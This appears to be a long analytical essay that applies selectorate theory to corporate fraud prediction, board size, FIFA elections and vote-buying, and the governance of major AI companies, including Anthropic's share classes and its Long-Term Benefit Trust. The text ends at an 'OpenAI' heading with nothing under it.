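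The evidence on coalition size is mixed. In the main estimates, adding an officer who receives options raises the odds of a later accusation by about 18%, as the theory predicts. Adding an outside director lowers the odds by about 9%, even though it also increases the number of officers and directors. In a version of the test that uses the gap between actual and expected pay, the estimated effect of the number of officers and directors is the opposite of what the theory predicts and is statistically insignificant.

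Beasley (1996), in *An empirical analysis of the relation between the board of director composition*, compared 75 companies that had committed fraud with 75 that had not, and found that the companies without fraud had significantly higher percentages of outside directors. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith interpret a larger number of outside directors as a sign of a smaller coalition. A simpler explanation for the finding is that outside directors are better at catching fraud. Both explanations predict Beasley's result, so it can't help us choose between them.

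The theory fits the results for the number of shares less well. A larger S should make the chief executive safer and fraud less tempting, but doubling the number of shares is associated with about 60% higher odds of an accusation. Part of the reason may be that large companies attract more scrutiny. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) point out in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that specialist lawyers search the accounts of listed companies after large share price falls, and that big companies offer the most lucrative claims.

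Ownership concentration fits the theory better. The risk of fraud rises with concentration up to a score of about 0.33, where the odds are roughly 3.4 times those at zero, and then falls. Selectorate theory explains this by saying that large owners threaten the chief executive's job until ownership is so concentrated that the chief executive is in effect the owner. The score's flaws make it hard to be confident that it measures this threat.

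Research that doesn't use selectorate theory gives some support to the idea that insecure managers manipulate accounts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Takeover Threats, Job Security Concerns, and Earnings Management* (2017) describes a cross-country study in which takeover laws were associated with 7% to 8% more earnings management and opacity for the median company. The increase was significantly larger where managers were more likely to lose their jobs. This is better evidence for the motive than the pay comparison because it relates manipulation more directly to the risk of dismissal, but it doesn't show that a large coalition creates that risk.

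*Staggered Boards and Earnings Management* (Zhao and Chen, 2008) contrasts two views of staggered boards, where only some directors face election each year, which makes the leadership harder to replace. On the "quiet life" view, protected managers have less need to manipulate the accounts. On the "expropriation" view, protection lets them get away with more manipulation. Selectorate theory fits the "quiet life" view, but a secure chief executive who keeps whatever is left after rewarding supporters could plausibly manipulate the accounts either less or more.

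### How well the model predicted accusations

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also tried to predict fraud. They estimated the model on company-years up to 1996, then applied it to 255 later ones and sorted these into five groups by predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Company-years | Accused of fraud in the next two years | Share accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 163 | 4 | 2% |
| Low | 46 | 6 | 13% |
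| Moderate | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| High | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Highest | 13 | 11 | 85% |

The share accused was under 2.5% in the lowest group and 85% in the highest. The model's ROC score was 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. This means that if we pick at random one company-year that preceded an accusation and one that didn't, the model gives the first a higher risk about 88% of the time.

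These are good results for a model that uses only public filings, but the 85% comes from 13 company-years. A 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 13 runs from about 55% to 98%, and even that range assumes the cases are independent, which they aren't. Enron and Xerox were each in the highest group in 1997, 1998 and 1999, so those two companies appear to supply six of the 13 cases.

The test is also only partly a forecast. The model codes a company-year as fraudulent if the alleged fraud came within the next two years. Enron's alleged fraud in 1998 therefore made its 1996 accounts a positive case in the data used to build the model, and the same is true of Xerox. This means the data behind Enron's high-risk rating in 1997 included Enron's own case. An investor in early 1997 could not have built this model, because nobody yet knew which companies would be accused of fraud.

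A second test avoids most of this problem. It estimates the model on a randomly chosen group of about half the companies and predicts fraud in the rest. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average ROC score was 0.785. The paper calls this test less realistic and less useful in practice than the first. The second test seems better for judging the theory, though, because it evaluates the model on companies that weren't used to estimate it. The score still means that the filings contain information about the risk of an accusation.

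The model's accuracy doesn't show that selectorate theory contributes to its predictions. Many of its 16 variables, such as options, dividends and the number of shares, would be of interest to an accountant who didn't know the theory. The paper doesn't run a fair test, which would compare the model's predictions with those of an equally detailed model based on another theory, or check how much accuracy is lost when the measures of coalition size (W) are left out.

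Fraud is also much more common in the sample than among listed companies, since the authors included every known case but only some of the other companies. This distorts predicted probabilities, so they report risk groups, but the 85% is still affected. In the test years, the highest-risk group contained 38% of the company-years that preceded an accusation and 0.9% of the others. If those rates held in a population where only 3% of company-years preceded an accusation, about 57% of the company-years in the highest-risk group would precede an accusation. At 1%, the figure would be about 30%. That would still help an auditor decide which accounts to check first, but it would not be enough to presume guilt.

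Accusations are a poor measure of fraud. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients came under much closer scrutiny, which exposed additional frauds. From these, Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The detected cases in their study are allegations that ended in settlements, so some of those companies may have been innocent.

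Some of the 372 randomly chosen companies were therefore probably committing fraud without getting caught, so the model may partly predict which companies get caught. If large, widely held companies face more scrutiny, that would explain why having more shares raises a company's predicted risk when, under the theory, it should lower it.

### Evidence on board size and firm value

The finding that larger coalitions go with faster growth conflicts with much research on boards. *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (Yermack, 1996) studied 452 large US industrial companies between 1984 and 1991 and found that those with smaller boards had higher values of Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. An earlier version, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors* (Yermack, 1994), covered 792 companies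 and found that value declined as boards grew from four to ten members and then levelled off.

Yermack also reports that small boards gave chief executives stronger incentives through the threat of dismissal. This is a more serious problem for the theory than the result on value, because the prediction about fraud depends on larger coalitions making the job less safe. A large board may be harder to organize against the chief executive. In the basic model a single defection can bring down the chief executive, but real directors have to find allies, and each may hope that someone else will start. Adding directors would then increase the number of supporters the chief executive needs but make it harder for opponents to act together.

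It is less certain that small boards cause higher company values. Wintoki and colleagues first reproduced the usual negative link between board size and performance. When they accounted for past performance, the estimated effect shrank by more than 90% and became statistically insignificant. They also found no effect with their full method, which additionally accounted for lasting differences between companies. That method uses a company's own history to separate cause from effect, and it can give wrong results if something unmeasured changes both the board and performance. But the same concern applies at least as strongly to the 2004 results on growth.

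German law provides something closer to an experiment. Companies with more than 10,000 employees need a supervisory board of at least 16 members, while somewhat smaller companies need only 12. A simple majority therefore rises from seven to nine. In *Does Board Size Matter?* (2023), Jenter, Schmid and Urban compared companies on either side of the threshold and found that return on assets was 2 to 3 percentage points lower just above it, and Tobin's Q was about 0.20 lower. They found similar falls in performance when the rule took effect in 1976.

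Their main comparison has only 67 companies, and the results may not apply to the United States because employees fill half the seats on these boards. They found no evidence that larger boards replaced chief executives less often or paid executives more, though those estimates are imprecise. Forcing companies to have larger boards seems to have hurt shareholders. Selectorate theory would predict a benefit if board size were a good measure of W. US companies also seem to prefer smaller boards. The average board shrank from 11 members to 9 after the 1950s, even though companies grew much larger.

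Who sits on the board may matter more than the number of seats. *Board Composition* (2026) reports recent research showing that boards that had replaced more of their members were more likely to replace the chief executive after weak performance. Two nine-member boards can therefore have the same formal W but differ greatly in how likely they are to remove the chief executive.

### When to use these measures

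No later study appears to have repeated the 2004 test on newer data, and few have tried to measure W and S in companies. Waseda University's *Boardroom Battles* (2025) describes the closest recent work, a study of 2,071 Chinese listed companies. The researchers classified boards by their members' backgrounds. Once companies had met their financial targets, those with stronger groups of finance specialists were more likely to raise dividends, and those with stronger groups of former officials gave more to charity without cutting dividends. This suggests that leaders' choices depend on what their supporters want, but the study doesn't estimate how many supporters a leader needs.

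Measures from filings are best used only to compare large numbers of listed companies with similar voting rules and no controlling owner. Before using one, the analyst should count the formal coalition by hand at about ten of the companies and drop the measure if its ranking differs from the hand count. Any result should also hold after controlling for company size and past performance.

For a single company, counting by hand is safer. An error of three people hardly matters in an average over 400 companies, but on a board of nine it can change the conclusion about whether the chief executive has enough support to stay. Counting by hand is also safer for private companies, which usually publish too little for these measures to work.

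## Checking the method on sports federations

A coalition is easiest to count by hand when outsiders can see who votes and how many votes each side gets. International sports federations come close to this. In FIFA, for example, 211 member associations each have one vote in the Congress that elects the president. Newspapers report the totals, and FIFA announces how much money it plans to give the associations.

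FIFA also fits the model's assumptions better than most companies do. Shareholders can sell their shares, but an association must stay in FIFA to play in the World Cup, as *Quid Pro Quo!* (Richau, Emrich and Follert, 2019) points out. The law did little to limit private goods. FIFA is based in Switzerland, where courts convicted nobody of private corruption between 2004 and 2014, according to *Sociology of a scandal* (Bayle and Rayner, 2016). If selectorate theory fails to explain FIFA, it is unlikely to do better with listed companies.

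Leaders' own rewards have been harder to see. Pielke's *Obstacles to accountability in international sports governance* notes that FIFA refused to disclose the salary of Sepp Blatter, its president from 1998 to 2015. Brookings (2020) puts his salary at more than $1 million a year, while a former FIFA marketing director guessed about 15 million Swiss francs.

### What a vote costs

If all 211 associations vote, a candidate needs a simple majority of 106 votes to win a presidential election with two candidates. With three or more, a candidate needs two-thirds, or 141 votes, to win on the first ballot. If nobody reaches that, later ballots eliminate the candidates with the fewest votes until two remain, and a simple majority decides between them.

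FIFA's executive committee, which used to choose the hosts of the World Cup, had 24 members, so 13 votes guaranteed success. In December 2010, when the committee chose Russia for 2018 and Qatar for 2022, 12 votes were enough because FIFA had suspended two members for allegedly trying to sell their votes. The International Olympic Committee (IOC), which chooses the host of the Olympic Games, is much larger. It has up to 115 members, so a bid needs at most 58 votes to win.

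*The Dictator's Handbook* compares the alleged price of a vote in the two bodies. The table adds the $40,000 that Mohamed bin Hammam, a challenger for the FIFA presidency, allegedly offered Caribbean officials in 2011 (Menary 2011).

| Decision | Votes needed | Alleged price of one vote | Implied cost of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup hosts, 2010 | 12 of 22 | $800,000 | $9.6 million |
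| Host of the 2012 Olympics | 58 of 115 | $100,000–200,000 | $5.8–11.6 million |
| FIFA president, 2011 | 105 of 208 | $40,000 | $4.2 million |

Smith used the first two rows in the talk that the Carnegie Council transcribed. With about four times as many people to bribe, he said, the price of each vote falls to about a quarter. He concluded that a vote with thousands of electors, such as all recent Olympic medallists, would force bidders to compete on the quality of their plans.

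As the electorate grows, the price per vote falls, as the theory predicts, but the total cost of buying a majority doesn't rise. Buying the FIFA presidency at the alleged price would have cost less than half as much as buying a World Cup. A larger electorate therefore helps prevent bribery only if each bribe becomes too small to outweigh what the voter would gain from a better decision. $40,000 may still be a lot of money to the head of a small Caribbean association. If the roughly 13,500 athletes at the Beijing and Vancouver Games had the vote, a briber with $10 million could offer each member of a majority only about $1,500.

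The prices are also weak evidence. The $800,000 is what one FIFA official, Amos Adamu, asked for in a newspaper sting. Sports Illustrated's *Breaking Point* (1999) reported that Salt Lake City's bid committee for the 2002 Winter Olympics gave 14 IOC members close to $400,000 in cash, housing, scholarships and jobs. That is about $29,000 each, between a seventh and a third of the alleged price of an IOC vote in the later scandal. The IOC had roughly 100 voters both times, so the price of a vote depends on more than the number of voters.

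A bidder also rarely needs to buy a whole majority. London beat Paris to host the 2012 Olympics by 54 votes to 50, so three members could have reversed the result by switching sides. In 2000 Germany won the right to host the 2006 World Cup by 12 votes to 11 after one member abstained. Such close margins may be why vote-buying can matter even if few members take part. Marc Hodler, a Swiss IOC member, said in 1998 that at least 5% to 7% of his colleagues had taken or solicited bribes, according to Olympedia's *Olympic Bribery Scandal*. In a body of 115, that would be six to eight people.

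### Havelange, Blatter and the 2015 indictments

João Havelange of Brazil won the FIFA presidency in 1974, after campaigning around the world in a way no sports president had before. FIFA then had 143 members, and most that joined later came from developing countries. Havelange promised them development projects and more places at the World Cup. Richau and colleagues describe how deals with sponsors such as Adidas and Coca-Cola gave him the money to keep those promises.

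Havelange also took money himself. FIFA's marketing partner, ISL, paid 160 million Swiss francs in bribes between 1989 and 2001. Havelange and his son-in-law, who ran Brazilian football, received 41 million of that money, according to documents that Bayle and Rayner cite.

Blatter, Havelange's secretary general, won the 1998 election to succeed him by 111 votes to 80. A British journalist alleged that supporters had bought African votes for Blatter, but nobody proved it. Before the 2011 election Blatter promised $1 billion for development. He ran unopposed after bin Hammam withdrew over the alleged payments in the Caribbean.

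Havelange lasted 24 years and Blatter 17, although the formal count suggests that both should have been insecure. With W at 106 and S at 211, W/S is about one half, so the loyalty norm should be weak. Richau and colleagues explain the long tenures partly by the incumbent's control of grants, since a challenger can only promise money that the president can already spend. The effective coalition may also have been much smaller than 106, if regional leaders could deliver their members' votes.

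On 27 May 2015 US prosecutors published charges against 14 people, nine of them FIFA officials, over bribes and kickbacks worth about $150 million. Swiss police arrested seven officials at a Zurich hotel. Two days later FIFA's Congress re-elected Blatter by 133 votes to 73. He was a few votes short of the two-thirds then needed to win outright, but his opponent, Prince Ali of Jordan, withdrew before a second round. Four days after that, Blatter announced that he would step down.

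The theory explains Blatter's re-election well, because criminal charges against some officials did not change what most associations received. It explains his fall less well. The prosecutors had no vote, but they would pass the test for essential non-voters because they could act alone and threaten him personally.

Bayle and Rayner explain the timing better. FIFA had survived years of allegations because they came from journalists alone or insiders alone. In 2015 prosecutors, newspapers, sponsors and politicians turned against Blatter at about the same time, and each new critic made joining in seem safer.

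In February 2016 FIFA's Congress elected Gianni Infantino president. He was previously general secretary of UEFA, the European confederation. Congress also replaced the executive committee with a larger Council, which now has 37 members, and limited presidents to three four-year terms. Richau and colleagues doubt that much changed, because Infantino still decided who held the most important posts and both heads of the ethics committee soon lost theirs.

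### Whether a wider vote changed the choice of hosts

Blatter proposed in June 2011 that Congress should choose World Cup hosts from a list drawn up by the executive committee. In the worked example from the model section, raising the required majority from 13 of 24 voters to 106 of 211 reduces private goods from 88% of rewards to 49%. The theory therefore predicts that the change would reduce private deals but not end them. Menary warned that it could instead spread corruption to more people.

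The first contested vote under the new rule fits the theory. In 2018 FIFA's Congress chose a joint bid from the United States, Canada and Mexico over Morocco's, by 134 votes to 65. The winners promised much higher profits, which FIFA could share among all its members. There were no allegations afterwards on the scale of those from 2010.

But there has been no contest since. In December 2024 Congress approved Morocco, Portugal and Spain for 2030 and Saudi Arabia for 2034 by acclamation, with one bid for each tournament. FIFA had opened the 2034 bidding only to Asia and Oceania, and countries had less than a month to declare interest. The Council, where 19 votes are a majority, had approved these arrangements, so a much smaller group had settled the outcome before the 211 associations voted on the hosts.

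The IOC has moved in the same direction. In 2021 its members voted on Brisbane as the only candidate for the 2032 Olympics. Without a contested vote, rival bidders have no reason to bribe voters, but whoever selects the candidate has more power.

It is hard to say how much the wider vote contributed to the cleaner contest in 2018, because the American prosecutions had made bribery far more dangerous by then and could have changed behavior even if the old committee had kept the decision. A fair test would need another contested vote, preferably one where the less profitable bid came from a very rich government.

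### Infantino's campaign for a fourth term

Infantino is standing again in the election on 18 March 2027. FIFA treats his first term as incomplete, so it does not count towards the three-term limit. He announced his candidacy in April 2026, and by early May the African, Asian and South American confederations had promised to support him, according to Finance Football's *Infantino to run for re-election as FIFA president* (2026).

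On 28 July he proposed a new company, part-owned by private investors, to run the World Cup and other competitions. Hürriyet Daily News' *FIFA scraps private investment plan after backlash* reports that FIFA hoped to raise up to $4.2 billion. Each association could receive a one-off payment of $20 million in early 2027, and its regular funding for the next four years would rise from $8 million to $20 million. The one-off payments alone add up to $4.22 billion, so FIFA would have sold about a fifth of the company and given the voters the equivalent of all the proceeds around the time of the election.

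The plan lasted only four days, although a crude version of the theory would predict that the associations would take the money. CBS News' *European soccer says it has lost confidence in FIFA chief Gianni Infantino* (2026) describes a backlash that grew daily. The North American confederation, CONCACAF, also turned against Infantino, and its Asian counterpart welcomed the plan's withdrawal. Associations that expect to stay in FIFA for decades had good reason to object, because the investors would have taken part of the future income. A $20 million payment also matters much less to the German association than to a small one.

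By October Infantino had regained much of his support. Brown (2026) reports in *African associations back Infantino as he promises more funding* that the African confederation's president, Patrice Motsepe, announced unconditional backing from all 54 members. Infantino promised to keep looking for more money for Africa but gave no figure. The Asian confederation also backed him later that month.

Philippe Diallo, who heads the French federation, and Kohzo Tashima, the honorary president of Japan's, entered the race against Infantino before nominations closed on 18 November. Each needed nominations from at least five associations. Gallagher (2026) reports in *FIFA receives three presidential bids as Infantino faces challengers* that FIFA's electoral committee still has to approve all three candidates and must announce its decision by 18 February.

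On 23 November South America's ten associations repeated their endorsement. By then, according to *CONMEBOL unanimously backs Infantino re-election bid* (Gallagher, 2026), FIFA had announced a $6.35 billion development program for the next four years, including $25 million for each association. That is less than the $40 million in total that the abandoned plan offered each association, but more than three times the original $8 million. The new allocation comes to $6.25 million a year. Infantino says FIFA's development program invested $1 billion in Africa over ten years, or about $1.9 million a year for each association there.

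These equal payments account for 83% of the program. In the theory's terms, they are closer to dividends than to bribes, because an association that votes for Diallo should receive the same amount. Diallo could also promise to continue them. They may improve Infantino's reputation, but they don't give anyone a strong reason to fear a change of president.

Benefits that a president can direct to particular regions should affect loyalty more. For example, Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay will each host a match at the 2030 World Cup, and the South American confederation wants to expand that tournament from 48 teams to 64.

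### How 211 voters can become a few

FIFA's members belong to six confederations. The table uses Richau and colleagues' membership figures for 2019, which add up to the current total of 211. The last column gives the Banzhaf index for a simple majority, assuming each confederation votes as a bloc.

| Confederation | Votes | Share of votes | Share of voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (UEFA) | 55 | 26% | 29% |
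| Africa (CAF) | 54 | 26% | 29% |
| Asia (AFC) | 46 | 22% | 21% |
| North and Central America and the Caribbean (CONCACAF) | 35 | 17% | 7% |
| Oceania (OFC) | 11 | 5% | 7% |
| South America (CONMEBOL) | 10 | 5% | 7% |

Africa, Asia and South America have 110 votes, four more than a majority. (Finance Football gives Africa and Asia 101 votes, but one of the Asian confederation's 47 members appears not to belong to FIFA.) South America's ten votes are as useful to Africa and Asia as CONCACAF's 35, because either bloc would give them a majority, and South America has fewer associations to persuade. Europe and Africa could elect a president on their own, so Diallo's best chance is probably to win over African associations.

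If confederation leaders control their members' votes, Infantino's effective coalition could be as small as three people. FIFA has sometimes worked this way. According to a newspaper article archived by News Sniffer, Jack Warner, who ran CONCACAF for two decades, passed on money from FIFA to his associations and expected them to vote exactly as he instructed.

Confederation presidents also need support from their own members. A majority is 28 associations in Africa, 24 in Asia and six in South America. If the other associations followed their confederations' decisions, these 58 could choose FIFA's president.

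But the presidential ballot is secret, so a confederation can't check which members obeyed. In 2016 Sheikh Salman of Bahrain was president of the Asian confederation and had the African confederation's endorsement. The two confederations had almost 100 votes, but he received only 85 in the first round and lost to Infantino in the second. Members sometimes disagree with their confederation in public too. *Four more nations come out in support of Gianni Infantino* (Chicken, 2026) reported that several associations defended Infantino in August against their own confederation's criticism. In October, every European association except Azerbaijan's declared that it had lost confidence in him.

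Infantino's lead is therefore less secure than it looks. The Jamaica Observer's *Infantino claims he is backed by 'vast majority' in bid for re-election* (2026) reports that he claims the support of the "vast, vast majority" of associations, but the three blocs that have declared for him make up 52%. If five of their members defected and he gained nobody elsewhere, he would have 105 votes and lose. Japan will presumably defect to Tashima. If all three candidates reach the ballot, Infantino would need 31 votes from outside the blocs to win in the first round. He probably has some of these, since the blocs are only his declared support.

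His opponents could have acted sooner. Ross-Murray explains in *How Do FIFA Presidential Elections Work?* that a fifth of the associations, or 43, can request an early election. UEFA's members could have done this without help, but they have only about half the votes needed to win, so an early election would have been of little use to them without support from other associations.

The March result will be informative even if Infantino wins. If he gets about 110 votes or more in a two-way contest, the bloc leaders may be able to deliver what they promised. A much lower total would show that many associations had ignored their confederations, so it would be a mistake to treat three regional leaders as his whole coalition.

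### Other explanations for FIFA's politics

Public-choice economists study how self-interested voters and officials behave under different rules. Emrich (2020) applies their Buchanan-Tullock model to FIFA, in which requiring more people to agree protects members from decisions that harm them but makes agreement take more time and effort. Selectorate theory mostly leaves out the time and effort of reaching agreement. They could be one reason FIFA's Council narrows the choice of hosts before Congress votes.

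Richau and colleagues describe FIFA as a political machine, like the party organizations that once ran American cities by exchanging favors for votes. This patronage account overlaps with selectorate theory but predicts more specifically who will be loyal. Since every vote counts equally and the same grant matters more to a poor association, leaders should concentrate favors on poor members. This prediction fits the current division between Africa and Europe better than W and S alone, which don't distinguish between voters. Richau and colleagues also find that leaders spread favors over their whole term rather than saving them for elections.

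A third explanation is that many associations support the president because they think the system treats them fairly. The Caravan's *Offside* (2015) explains that countries FIFA had marginalized gained a larger role under Havelange. The World Cup had one African team, Zaire, in 1974 and ten in 2026. Ethics & International Affairs' *FIFA and the Reform vs. Representation Conundrum* (2015) argues that self-interest hindered appeals for better governance, but so did a reluctance to follow Europeans and Americans. Some European reformers added to that reluctance by proposing to replace equal votes with weighted ones.

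These accounts differ on what would happen if a challenger credibly offered African associations the same money and World Cup places. If patronage matters most, many should be willing to switch, but if legitimacy does, they would still hesitate to support a candidate Europe had chosen. Diallo's campaign comes close to this test, but a defeat would be hard to interpret because voters may doubt his promises.

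Development money is hard to classify under any of these theories. A new pitch benefits local players and helps the association's president win re-election at home. Money for a pitch can also be a bribe. Adamu's $800,000 was nominally for artificial pitches, but the deal required payment directly to him.

FIFA distributed more than $1 billion to associations between 2011 and 2014. Bayle (2015) calls the effects of individual projects questionable and hard to measure, and Harvard Growth Lab's *A Better FIFA Won’t Solve Football’s Ills* describes the payments as pork-barrel politics that seem to have done little to develop the game.

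An analyst can ask who decides on each payment and who receives it. Equal grants with published accounts are mostly a public good for the members. Project grants that the president's staff can approve or refuse are more useful for rewarding supporters, even if every pitch they fund gets built. It would be especially informative to compare project grants to associations that backed the winner of a past election with grants to those that didn't.

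### Partnerships and cooperatives

Some businesses also have large coalitions. In many law and accounting firms the partners elect the managing partner, and in a cooperative each member usually has one vote, however much they have invested. In a firm of 400 partners with equal votes and profit shares, a managing partner with $10 million to spend on favors could give 201 supporters just under $50,000 each. A rival who could raise the firm's profits by $24 million would offer every partner $60,000, so running the firm well is the better way to win votes.

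FIFA's electorate is about half that size, but its voters are delegates. Partners vote on their own income, while the head of a football association votes on behalf of players and clubs who may never receive the money. The head can also gain personally from a decision that does nothing for them. When voters are delegates, the analyst also needs to check who can remove them.

Membership figures can also exaggerate the size of a cooperative's coalition. A consumer cooperative may have a million members, but if 10,000 vote and the board nominates every candidate, its leaders need to satisfy far fewer than half a million people. Partners in a firm are more likely to take part, because they work there and much of their income depends on who runs it.

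## Who can remove the leaders of the main AI companies

A FIFA president needs 106 votes to win a contested election. At each of the largest AI companies, five or fewer people could remove the chief executive, and at two of them only the chief executive could do so.

The table applies the formal-coalition procedure to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, the parent company of Google. SpaceX has owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI since February 2026. Each number in parentheses is the size of the smallest group that could force the decision, assuming that everyone entitled to vote does so and that directors follow whoever can replace them. OpenAI's numbers are based on its boards at the end of 2025.

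| Company and chief executive | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can change the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | A trust elects four directors (3 trustees) and the founders elect three (4 founders) | The trust, through its four directors (3), or those four on their own (4) | The trust's directors and the founders together (7) |
| OpenAI, Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation (5) | The company's directors (4) or the foundation (5) | The foundation, with the company's board (5) |
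| SpaceX, Elon Musk | Musk (1) | Musk (1) | Musk (1) |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg (1) | Zuckerberg (1) | Zuckerberg (1) |
| Alphabet, Sundar Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin (2) | Page and Brin (2), or a majority of the board | Page and Brin (2) |

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic has the most complicated rules of the five companies. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its initial public offering had closed, and a new share structure took effect at the closing. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the announcement, describes five classes of shares.

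| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, adding up to 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
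| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers everything Anthropic puts to its shareholders as a whole, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. If every Class A holder voted against the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warns investors they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

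The founders' majority is larger than 50.1%, because they also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company. Class N shares, which have no general vote, make up at least a third of the company, so the founders' Class A shares probably add about 7 percentage points to their share of the vote.

Some of Anthropic's largest owners have no say in who leads it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Amazon held 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares. These shares generally become Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A sale would therefore create new voters, but they would share the same 49.9% of the vote.

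### When the founders disagree or leave

The seven founders are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A company called the Founder LLC holds their Class F share, and a majority of the founders who remain in it decides how to vote. As founders leave, the number needed to control the same 50.1% falls from four (with seven or six founders) to three (with five or four) and then two (with three).

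If no majority of the founders can agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes are in favor of a proposal, 60% of Class F votes are also counted in favor, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. The Class A shareholders therefore decide the outcome when the founders are divided, which gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences before a vote.

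Seven founders can't deadlock on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but six could split three to three. An election with several candidates could also leave no one with a majority. The Amodeis need the votes of two of the other five founders to control the share, and four of those five could outvote them.

The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then decide general votes alone, but they could not replace the board quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. If the trust's share had also disappeared, a shareholder who won every seat up for election would need two annual elections to get a majority on a board of seven.

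### The trust and its directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees. Anthropic says it designed the trust to keep them free of any financial interest in the company, and they own no shares. At first the trust could elect only a minority of the directors, but its power grew in stages, and since February 2026 it has been able to elect four of the seven.

Four trustees were in office at the time of the offering. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in 2026.

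Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, according to Zinner, who cites the final prospectus. They serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. Three people can therefore decide who joins the trust and, presumably, whose term it renews. In selectorate theory terms, the trust is a nonprofit board that fills its own vacancies, but its members have fewer private goods to protect because they own no shares whose value might depend on keeping a particular chief executive.

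The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint another trustee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors there, but it exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. Advance notice gives the founders time to object, but not a veto.

The trust has no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If the trustees wanted a new chief executive, they would have to act through the directors.

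When all seven seats are filled, dismissing Dario Amodei takes four votes, so the trust's four directors could do it on their own. To keep his job, he needs the vote of at least one of them, as well as his own and those of the other two directors. But in early October one of the trust's seats was empty. Jay Kreps had left it in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's remaining directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who served with the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

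If one of the trust's seats is empty, the trust loses its majority. With six directors, a dismissal still requires four votes, so the trust's three directors would need another to join them. Amodei could keep his job with his own vote, his sister's and one more. Under the charter in force before the offering, he could also break a tie on any question where he had no conflict of interest. He would have a conflict in a vote on his own job, but probably not in a vote on when to release a model.

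According to Zinner, the trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats. Without it, the trust could fill only three, which would have the same effect as a vacancy. The table's count of three trustees assumes that the approval is given.

### How the trust and the founders can both have a majority

The trust has a majority of the board seats, and the founders have a majority of the general vote. *Popular AI* warns against adding the two together because they are shares of different things. Which majority matters depends on the decision.

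- Dismissing the chief executive is up to the board. The trust's directors can do it even if all seven founders object.
- On a shareholder proposal, the founders win even if every trustee objects. They also elect the three remaining directors.
- A merger or a change to the charter normally needs both. Delaware law requires the board to approve it before shareholders vote, so the trust's directors and the founders can each block it.

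This gives the founders much less protection than their 50.1% suggests. Zuckerberg could use his majority at Meta to replace directors who dismissed him. Anthropic's founders could replace at most three directors, too few to reverse a dismissal. But the trust needs the founders' agreement to sell the company or remove their special share.

### What employees can vote on

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust, but only with the employees' support. Before the filing became public, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' shares as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes them as votes on specified protections.

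Class E shares carry a vote only on the questions that the charter reserves for them, so they don't give employees a general veto over management or a vote in ordinary elections of directors. For an override, the founders must first agree among themselves, which takes four of them while all seven remain. They must then win the required share of the employee vote, which they can't supply themselves because founders don't receive Class E shares.

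The share required for an override largely determines how secure the trust is. If a simple majority of votes cast were enough, founders who had just lost a popular chief executive might win easily. A threshold of 85% of all employees would let a fairly small group of dissenters protect the trust. Any estimate of the threshold should start from the Class E provisions of the charter, not from the word "tie-breaker".

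Earlier versions of the rules let investors override the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an older charter in which one route required 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's votes. By October 2026, loops found no provision in the charter that let other shareholders overrule the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock needed the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes. Moving the power to override the trust from investors to founders and staff fits the company's stated aim of resisting investor pressure. It also gives that power to people who work for the chief executive or founded the company with him.

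The override makes it harder to say who is in charge. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them leave. KSL puts the trust ahead of the founders in board elections. Both descriptions can be right. The trust has the stronger position in any ordinary vote on the chief executive, but its directors may hesitate to use it if they expect the founders and employees to reverse the decision.

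How quickly a group can act could matter. A board can dismiss a chief executive in one evening, while an employee vote takes longer to organize. But at OpenAI in 2023, employees who had no vote helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman within a few days.

### OpenAI

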